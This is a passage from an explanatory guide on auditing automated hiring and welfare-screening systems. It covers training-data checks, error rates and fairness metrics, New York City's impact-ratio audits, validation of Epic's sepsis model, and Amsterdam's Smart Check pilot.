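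The auditor can't run this test without knowing each person's group. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced part of Article 10 in July 2026, allows developers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The article's list of sensitive data does not include sex or age.

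Two of these conditions could obstruct an audit. The article bars "other parties" from accessing the sensitive data but doesn't specify whether an outside auditor is one of them. The developer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, after which nobody can repeat the test. Until regulators clarify whether auditors may have access, the cautious arrangement is for the auditor to write the test, watch the developer run it on the developer's servers, and keep only the totals for each group.

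### Overlap between training and test data

If some of the test records are also in the training data, the model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data. For example, if the developer split job applications at random, someone who sent the same résumé to five employers could appear in both the training and the test data.

The auditor can find test applications that are exact copies of training data by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, and near copies by comparing names, email addresses and passages of text. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 test applications come from people who are also in the training data. The model agrees with the label for 95% of those 600 and for 80% of the other 1,400. The developer would report 84.5% accuracy, but accuracy for people who aren't in the training data is only 80%. A drop like this after the auditor removes the overlap is a sign that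 the developer's test failed to measure the model's accuracy for new people.

A single field can also leak the outcome the model is meant to predict. If the old records include a staff number, which only successful applicants received, the model can "predict" hiring from whether that field is blank, but this won't work for new applicants because none of them has a staff number. The auditor should ask when each field was filled in and be suspicious of any field that predicts the label almost perfectly.

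### Changes since collection

The last check compares the current data with the data used to train the model. The auditor needs the date of each application, a log of later edits, and a fingerprint of the training file taken on the day the developer trained the model. If the current file doesn't match that fingerprint, the developer may have cleaned the data after training, and the auditor could be approving data that the model never used.

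Training data can also be out of date. If the newest application dates from 2019, the data contains nothing about qualifications introduced later. How much this matters depends on who applies today and for which jobs.

### When nobody will disclose the training data

Suppose the developer's next version sends each application to another company's general-purpose language model, which reads the qualifications and proposes a score. That company won't disclose the model's training data, and neither the hospital group nor the tool's developer can force it to. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but an auditor can't tell from a summary whether the labels were sound or whether a particular résumé was included.

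The tool's developer might also argue that most of Article 10 doesn't apply to it. Under paragraph 6, a developer who uses no "techniques involving the training of AI models" is responsible only for its testing data. A company that only writes instructions for someone else's model could claim this exemption, but the system it sells still depends on a model that somebody trained, which weakens the claim. A contract can avoid the argument by applying the data criteria to every model inside the tool.

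The auditor should request the records in writing and note who refuses. The same seven checks still apply to the developer's test data and to everything the developer added to the tool, such as example applications with ideal answers. Nobody can rule out that the language model was trained on older test cases, so the auditor should use applications that arrived after the model's release and never appeared online. Independent raters should supply the correct answers.

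The hospital group can also limit what the model does. If the model only extracts qualifications, a recruiter can check them against the application, which is not possible with a score. If the hospital group cares more about whether the training data was lawfully obtained than about convenience, it should buy a tool whose developer can document that data.

Good results on the new applications would be evidence about performance. They would not entitle the auditor to state that the training data were lawful, representative or fairly labelled. The report should also avoid the phrase "we found no evidence of bias in the training data", which is true of anyone who has never seen them. It could state instead:

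> The language model's supplier did not disclose its training data, and we did not examine them. We reach no conclusion about their origin, legal basis, coverage or labels, or about whether they include older test cases. Our performance results apply only to the version and the applications we tested.

If the audit criteria require proof of lawful origin, the tool can't meet that requirement. A legislator who expects most new hiring tools to contain such models must either keep those tools off the market or permit them for limited tasks with this statement in the published report.

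## Auditing model performance

The developer of the screening tool may advertise a single accuracy figure, such as 92%. To judge that figure, an auditor needs to know what the developer counted as a correct answer, which applicants the errors affect, and how much the result might differ in another sample. New York City's hiring law requires only a comparison of how often each group passes, and a tool can do well on that comparison even if it cannot identify good ward clerks.

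### What counts as a correct decision

Agreement with past hiring decisions is a poor measure of performance, because those decisions can carry the old employers' biases. The auditor needs to compare the scores with an outcome that the hospital group could defend to a rejected applicant. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (2024) accept three kinds of evidence that a hiring test is valid: evidence that its scores predict important parts of job performance, that it resembles the work, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) gives a coding interview as an example of a test that resembles the work. Software that reads résumés doesn't resemble a ward clerk's work, so its developer mainly needs evidence that the scores predict performance.

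The hospital group can observe performance only in the people it hires. Even if all of them do well, the tool may have rejected hundreds of others who would have done just as well. One remedy is to have experienced recruiters rate a sample of applications from both sides of the cut-off without seeing the scores. Another is to send the hospital group's own recruiter a random 2% of the low-scoring applications, mixed in with those that passed the cut-off and with all scores hidden. Some of those low-scoring applicants will get jobs, and the group can then observe how well they actually perform, which a rating exercise can't show.

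Of last year's 10,000 applications, 4,000 reached the cut-off of 60 and 6,000 did not. Suppose the auditor samples 300 from each group, and the raters judge 210 of those that passed and 45 of those that failed to be qualified. Scaled up to all 10,000 applications, this gives about 2,800 qualified applicants who passed and 900 who failed. The tool therefore rejected 900 of 3,700 qualified applicants, a false negative rate of 24%. An auditor who ignored the different sizes of the two groups would calculate 45 out of 255, or 18%. Because of sampling error, the 24% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 29%, which the report should give with the estimate.

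Someone also has to decide how accurate a tool must be. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that sell recruitment software and found that they tended to set their own targets. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes one company that launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random". That tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct. The ICO considers the same standard usually insufficient for software that makes decisions without human intervention. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, concludes that many probably rely on solely automated decisions. A more useful minimum standard would compare the tool with what the hospital group would do without it, such as having a recruiter skim each application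 for a minute.

### Errors and scores in each group

A false negative harms a qualified applicant, while a false positive (an unqualified applicant who passes) mostly takes up some of the hospital group's time. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. It can also make a poor tool look good when few applicants are qualified, since a tool that rejects everybody is 90% accurate if only one applicant in ten is qualified. The auditor should therefore measure the two error rates separately for each group of applicants.

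The next table shows a tool with the same error rates for older and younger applicants. More of the older applicants are qualified, perhaps because more of them have done office work.

| | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 600 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 480 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 80 | 140 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
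| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

Younger applicants pass at only 68% of the older group's rate, and those who pass are less likely to be qualified than older applicants who pass. The hospital group could equalise the pass rates by lowering the cut-off for people under 40, but then the error rates would differ. Even a perfect tool, which passed every qualified person and nobody else, would pass the younger group at half the older group's rate. These measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes it as well known that statistical measures of fairness are generally incompatible.

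The drafter or auditor therefore has to choose and justify the main criterion before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the developer can report whichever measure its tool satisfies. For the screening tool, the false negative rate is a good choice, because a recruiter reads the applications that pass and can catch a false positive, but nobody reviews the rejected ones. In a system that flags benefit claimants for fraud, wrongly flagging an honest claimant would probably matter most. If no trustworthy outcome measure is available, pass rates may be the best evidence, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends comparing them when the labels are unreliable.

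The auditor should also check calibration, which here means that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, regardless of group. The auditor sorts the rated applications into bands by score and compares the groups within each band. If raters find that, among applicants who scored 50 to 59, 15% of those with domestic qualifications are qualified but 40% of those with foreign qualifications are, the tool underrates applicants with foreign qualifications. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had this fault, since Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

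### New York City's arithmetic

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates its rule with an invented employer that uses software to screen résumés. The software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. White applicants were the most selected group, so their rate goes in the denominator:

- Black selection rate: 170 / 390 = 43.6%
- White selection rate: 412 / 797 = 51.7%
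- Impact ratio: 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84

The ratio is above 0.80, the common four-fifths threshold. But under the Uniform Guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still indicate a problem if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not indicate one if it is based on small numbers. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 0.96. The result is decent evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't establish whether the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

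The official example also contains a mistake. Its table of ethnic groups lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the software selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. A second table, which also divides the same people by sex, lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selected. Only the second pair of figures agrees with the totals for men and women, and it gives a ratio of 0.84. An auditor can catch this kind of error by adding up the columns. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which a group's selection rate did not match the numbers in the same table.

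For tools that give scores, the city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that this measure almost never detects bias, even in clear cases. If men average 60 points and women 54, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 8 in each group, the ratio of the averages is 0.90. At a cut-off of 60, half the men pass but only about 23% of the women, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.45. The median-based measure that replaced it is an improvement but still ignores the employer's cut-off.

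### What 250 missing answers can hide

The software in the city's example also assessed 250 people whose sex or ethnicity the employer did not know. The rule requires the auditor to report that number but leaves these people out of the calculation.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such gaps could move a result. If *x* people are missing, and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate must lie between

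*selected* / (*applicants* + *x*) and (*selected* + *x*) / (*applicants* + *x*).

The missing answers could hide a disadvantage for either group. If all 250 people with missing answers were Black, the Black selection rate could be as low as 170/640 (26.6%) if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 420/640 (65.6%) if it selected them all. Dividing by the white rate of 51.7% gives a ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. At the upper end, Black applicants would be the most selected group, so under the city's formula their ratio would be 1.00 and the white ratio would be 0.79.

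The people who left the question blank are unlikely to all belong to one group. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that they have the same mix of backgrounds as those who answered. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94 if the white rate stayed the same.

Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. When all of these people could belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. When they were assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% did. These are the shares of ratios that could be below 0.8, not estimates of how many are. They prefer the first assumption because it requires the least to be taken for granted, and because earlier research suggests that people with missing data seldom resemble the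 rest.

The employer can easily narrow the range because it knows whether each of the 250 people was selected, even if it doesn't know their ethnicity. If the software selected 100 of them and rejected 150, the lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants is 170/540 and the highest is 270/490. With the white rate unchanged, the ratio lies between 0.61 and 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for people with unknown backgrounds.

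Some developers fill the gaps by guessing gender and ethnicity, often from names. The ICO found that these developers generally could not show their guesses were reliable enough to deal with bias effectively. Guesses worked only for broad categories such as "Asian", and they can't reveal a disability. They also count as sensitive personal data under British law, and many applicants did not know about them. A voluntary questionnaire that the employer stores separately from the application is better. It will still leave gaps, so the auditor should calculate the bounds anyway.

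### Small groups and random scores

In the city's example, the software selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a selection rate of 41.2% and an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.68. The 95% confidence interval for the selection rate runs from 18% to 67%, which corresponds to impact ratios from about 0.35 to 1.29. Seventeen applicants are too few to show whether the tool disadvantages this group.

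With large groups, the ratio of pass rates is precise but may be unrelated to the tool's quality. For example, a tool could ignore the applications and score each person at random. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and half of all applicants passed, the women's pass rate would be between 92% and 109% of the men's in about 95 cases out of 100. The published audit would look excellent, even though the tool would reject half of the qualified applicants. If a group had only 17 members, the same tool would give it a ratio below 0.80 about one time in six, and the test would flag the tool even though it has no bias.

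A tool can also select accurately from one group and poorly from another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 in each group are qualified. The tool selects only the 500 qualified men, but it picks 500 women at random, about 250 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1.00, although the tool has rejected about half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. The women it selects will also do worse in the job, on average, than the men. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warned that someone could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later.

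New York had a practical reason to choose the impact ratio. As *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out, an employer can calculate it for a tool in daily use without knowing who was truly qualified. That makes the ratio worth calculating, but under the Uniform Guidelines an employer with a poor ratio must normally then show that its selection procedure is valid. New York adopted the ratio without that requirement.

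### What 116 published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them, starting in July 2023, when enforcement of the law began. They used search engines and looked through employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, where one report often led them to others. They also compared their list with those of other researchers. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and produced by 11 auditors. Because a report can cover several tools or jobs, they counted 116 separate audits.

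These reports are probably most of what was public, but they aren't a fair sample of hiring tools. They covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers had a reason not to publish embarrassing results, and those that considered their tools exempt had nothing to publish.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern. An audit can include 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, some of them tiny, so a low ratio may well occur by chance, and the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. In an earlier set of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the individual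 ratios were above 0.8.

Low ratios could also be missing from the reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The published ratios in those several audits cover only a minority of the people the tool assessed.

Of the reports, 16% used test data and 75% used records of real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. One auditor used randomly generated scores, and so in effect tested the random number function instead of the system. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. An auditor who sees exactly equal rates should ask how the data was made.

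Pooled records may explain why some results appeared in more than one report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures, which they called "silent duplicates", in reports that different employers had posted about what seemed to be the same tools. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some of the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling is legal, so the duplicates don't show wrongdoing, but a job applicant who read the Pfizer report could not tell how much of it was about Pfizer.

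The impact ratio formula also caused problems. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 when the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. In all but one of these audits, DCI Consulting Group had combined data in a way that sometimes changed the comparison group. In the remaining audit, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when identifying the highest rate. In audits of two HackerRank tools, one of which detects plagiarism, "selection" was the outcome applicants wanted to avoid, so a low ratio was better for the group.

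Despite these problems, one software company wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### The threshold's legal footing

The American rules behind the four-fifths threshold may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes, regardless of the employer's intent. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November and effect from January 2027. It had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. In July the EEOC (2026)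 also proposed ending the workforce reports that are the source of the sex and ethnicity categories in New York's rule.

These federal changes make it risky to define an audit by reference to a federal form, though they would not repeal a city's law, and New York never set a minimum ratio. A drafter should write the categories, the formula, any threshold and the requirement to show validity into the law or contract itself.

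### A minimum test plan

The following plan suits the screening tool and most similar systems:

1. **Before testing.** The auditor writes down the outcome measure, the groups, the main fairness criterion and the pass mark, with reasons. For example, the tool might fail if the false negative rate for any group is at least 10 percentage points higher than for the best-treated group and the difference is statistically significant.
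2. **Real conditions.** The auditor tests the version, settings and cut-off in use, on applications from the audit period. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a threshold for detecting bias, tuned on one set of data, transferred poorly to another, so thresholds from a different employer need a fresh check.
3. **Correct answers.** Independent raters who can't see the scores assess applications from both sides of the cut-off, and the auditor weights the two samples by the number of people they represent.
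4. **Errors and calibration.** The auditor reports both error rates and calibration for each group, with confidence intervals. Estimating a false negative rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 qualified people in each group. For smaller groups, the auditor examines every application and combines several years.
5. **Pass rates.** The auditor reports impact ratios at the actual cut-off, with bounds for missing data, and repeats the calculation at nearby cut-offs such as 55 and 65. If a different cut-off finds good clerks equally well with less difference between groups, the hospital group should use it. The Uniform Guidelines expect the same of employers that can choose between equally valid procedures.
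6. **Stability.** The auditor changes details that should not matter, such as the file format or the order of sections, and counts how many decisions change. The auditor also compares results month by month.
7. **A simple alternative.** The auditor runs the same test on a short checklist or a quick human reading. If the tool does no better, its accuracy is no argument for using it.

Auditors need to repeat tests more often when a tool contains a language model, because it may not give the same application the same score every time, as a fixed formula does. If the scores for the woman who got 57 vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points, she would reach 60 about one time in six. The auditor could score 200 applications ten times each and report how many sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Averaging several scores would make such decisions more consistent, but not more correct.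 Sending every borderline application to a recruiter may be safer.

Random variation also complicates tests for bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, compares candidates who differ only in name. It describes itself as a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit. It measures how often the decision changes and how far the score moves. It also measures whether the agent demands extra evidence about some groups more than others, which current audits of hiring tools don't examine. If two runs of an identical application give different decisions 8% of the time, a rate of 9% for applications with different names is weak evidence of bias. The auditor needs both figures and should also check whether the changes mostly go against the same group.

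The model's vendor may update it at any time, which can make test results out of date. The contract should require the developer to use a fixed version and to give the hospital group notice, perhaps 30 days, before any change to the model or its instructions. The auditor should leave the hospital group a saved set of 300 applications with their scores from repeated runs. Before each change takes effect, the hospital group scores the set on the new version, mixed in with ordinary applications so that the vendor can't easily recognise it. If, for example, 8% of the decisions change, when repeated runs of the old version changed only 3%, the hospital group should stop relying on the old results and the auditor should repeat the tests on the new version.

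## Auditing fit to the context of use

A screening tool that passes its performance tests can still be unfit for the context in which it is used. To judge its fit, the auditor examines how people use its scores, whom they screen, under what legal authority, and with what consequences.

| Check | Main methods | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use against intended use | Compare the developer's instructions with logs; observe staff | Managers shortlist nurses with a score built for ward clerks |
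| People served against people tested | Local validation; shadow running | Many applicants trained abroad, but few in the test data did |
| Cut-off and the cost of each error | Count errors at several cut-offs; trace what happened to people | Nobody can explain why the cut-off is 60 |
| How staff use the score | Logs, observation, altered scores | Recruiters almost never overrule it |
| Notice, explanation and appeal | Case sampling, test appeals, interviews | Applicants don't know that software scored them |
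| Legal basis | Compare the legal advice with actual practice | The advice assumes a human decision that nobody makes |
| A simpler rule or no prediction | Test the alternatives on the same cases | A checklist works as well |

To check actual use, the auditor asks where the score appears, then searches the logs for jobs and users that the answer left out. It is easy to overlook a cut-off becoming a ranking, as happens when a busy manager sorts applications by score and interviews the top ten. A tool that separates strong applicants from weak ones may be useless for choosing between an 88 and an 85. The auditor can catch this change by sitting with recruiters on an ordinary day and again during the January rush. People behave better when someone is watching, so the auditor should compare what they see with logs from other days. The report should list the uses that the evidence supports, which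 the DNA software audits in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* failed to do.

### The same error rates, a different population

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation. The model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and clears 90% of honest ones. Its developer tested it on claims that staff already found suspicious, 20% of which were fraudulent. The office runs it on every claim, and only 2% of those are fraudulent.

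| Per 1,000 claims | 20% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Honest claims | 800 | 980 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 160/240 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |

If *b* is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), the share of flags that are right is:

0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

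This reaches 50% when *b* is one ninth, or about 11%. At any lower base rate, most of the people the office investigates are honest.

The error rates are the same in both columns, so a performance audit that reported only those rates would reach the same result for both. But the office used to investigate one honest claimant for every two fraudulent claims it found, and now investigates six for every one. Whether the model is still suitable depends on what the office does after the model flags a claim. 98 unnecessary calls may be tolerable if a clerk only phones to ask for a missing payslip, but if the office stops payments while it investigates, 98 honest households lose income so that it can find 16 fraudulent claims. The auditor should trace a sample of flagged claims to the end and record how long each person went without money.

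The office could raise the cut-off, which would spare more honest people but miss more fraud. Someone with authority has to make that choice knowing these numbers. For the screening tool, suppose that lowering the cut-off from 60 to 55 would send 1,200 more applications a year to a recruiter, 300 of them from qualified people. At three minutes per application, the hospital group would need 60 more hours of a recruiter's time each year to give those 300 people a chance.

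### Local validation and shadow running

Error rates also often change when a system moves to a new place, so the auditor has to measure them there. Hospitals learned this from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 of its hospitalisations. A patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% given in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and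 only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Results at other hospitals ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital couldn't rely on either Michigan's figure or Epic's.

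In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It scored between 82% and 92% on the same measure and beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. At each site's own cut-off, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count.

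*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Epic replied that most of those tests covered first-generation models and that the company also advises local validation, according to the journalist Anuja Vaidya. That answer is fair for the second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

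An organisation can also test a system before anyone acts on it through shadow running, in which the system scores real cases but staff don't see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial of Epic's second model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. For almost six months in 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes. At a cut-off of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its performance varied considerably across three standard definitions of sepsis, so an auditor should choose the definition before the trial begins.

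Hiding the scores from clinicians also keeps them from influencing the outcome. Wong and colleagues studied a model that was already sending alerts, and their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the new model came into use.

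The hospital group could run its screening tool for three months without acting on the results, while recruiters read every application. They would have to read about 2,500, but the group would learn what the tool does with its own applicants before using it to reject any of them.

### How recruiters respond to a score

Shadow running can't show what recruiters do once they see the scores. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, people chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people also favoured candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The choices were hypothetical and 90% was the maximum, so a hospital recruiter might follow biased recommendations less often.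 But the experiment is good evidence against assuming that a person in the process will correct a biased score.

Staff can also pay too little attention to a system. With Epic's second model, clinicians would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A nurse who has checked 20 false alarms may be slow to check the next one.

Auditors often ask how frequently staff overrule a system, but that figure means little on its own. Suppose the hospital group now has a recruiter read every low-scoring application, and she overrules the score 2% of the time. The tool might be right about the other 98%, or she might be deferring to it. In the performance test, independent raters found that 45 of 300 low-scoring applicants, or 15%, were qualified, which helps to distinguish the two explanations. Even if all her overrides were correct, she caught at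 most two of every 15 people the tool had wrongly rejected.

A high override rate can also be a bad sign, for example if a reviewer mostly overturns rejections of applicants who went to her own school. The auditor should compare overrides across groups and check a sample of them against the raters' judgements.

An experiment answers this more directly. The auditor takes applications for jobs that the hospital group has already filled, raises or lowers the displayed scores at random, and asks recruiters whom they would invite. If they would invite 60% of the applicants when they see high scores and 30% of the same applicants when they see low ones, the displayed score alone changes the decision for at least 30% of them. Interviews can then help explain why. For example, a recruiter might have to write a paragraph each time she overrules the score but nothing when she agrees with it.

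### Notice, appeal and legal basis

To check notice and explanation, the auditor can pick 50 rejected applicants at random and collect everything the hospital group sent them. "Your application did not meet our criteria" gives an applicant nothing to correct, whereas a woman with a foreign certificate can learn what went wrong from "We found no recognised qualification in your application". The auditor can test whether an explanation works by showing it to people who have never seen the tool and asking what they would challenge.

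A small number of appeals may mean that applicants are satisfied or that they don't know they can appeal. If four of 6,000 rejected applicants appealed and three won, the auditor should suspect that others would have won too, though people with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal. The auditor should also interview people who never appealed, and pay them for their time. Advice centres can help find them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, and an auditor who talks only to staff runs that risk.

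An auditor can ask for the legal advice behind each use and check whether the facts it relies on are true, though the auditor can't rule on legality as a court would. If the hospital group's lawyers approved the tool because "a recruiter makes the final decision", and the logs show that nobody opens the low-scoring folder, the advice doesn't cover how the tool is used. Labelling the tool "decision support" may not stop its scores from counting as automated decisions either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

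### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications city investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes, and by the city's figures more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated the project together. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) gives their account.

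The city took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It carried out privacy and human rights assessments, and consulted academics and the firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. Staff also received training on the danger of trusting the model too much.

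The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that running everyone's data through a model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response but continued the project.

Amsterdam then tested the model without consequences for applicants. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged. The city had defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of people in every group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The city also measured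 its caseworkers' errors, which developers rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

A different measure would have led to the opposite conclusion about the model. Among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the others were flagged wrongly. The city kept its own measure and changed the weights of the training records until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that this change had made the model's bias against full-time parents worse, which the city hadn't checked.

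In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

A difference in base rates probably explains some of the extra flags. More than half of the past cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. At the error rates of the benefits office's model, 89% of flags would be right if half the cases deserved investigation, but only 38% would be right if 7% did. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have fixed the number of flags by raising the cut-off, but that the reversed bias was harder to explain.

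The city, however, states on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts also conflict. The Pulitzer Center story reports that caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse's technical account says the model replaced them entirely, which would have left the city with no comparison from the same months. Privacy law kept Lighthouse from seeing individual records, so it wrote tests for the city to run and received only totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor with access to the records could have settled much of this.

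In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. By the city's rough estimate, Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

People involved in the pilot drew different lessons from it. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers who were also biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea" that no test could fix. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

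Berkers is right that the model should be compared with caseworkers, not with a perfect system. But if Lighthouse's figures are correct, the model was no better than the caseworkers, so the city had little to gain by accepting a new bias. The tests without consequences worked, because they found a serious bias before it could affect anyone. The city was slower to ask whether it should be scoring applicants at all. It first presented its plan to the Participation Council about two years after design work began, when stopping had become expensive.

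### A simpler rule, or no prediction

Amsterdam also uses a much simpler system for self-employed people who apply for support. If an applicant's answers match official records and she expects to earn enough again within six months, the software grants the benefit without involving an employee. About 5% of applications are approved this way, according to the Algorithm Register. The rule can't replace Smart Check, because it doesn't look for errors in the remaining applications. But staff can explain it in a sentence, and when it goes wrong, the city usually pays too much instead of investigating an honest person.

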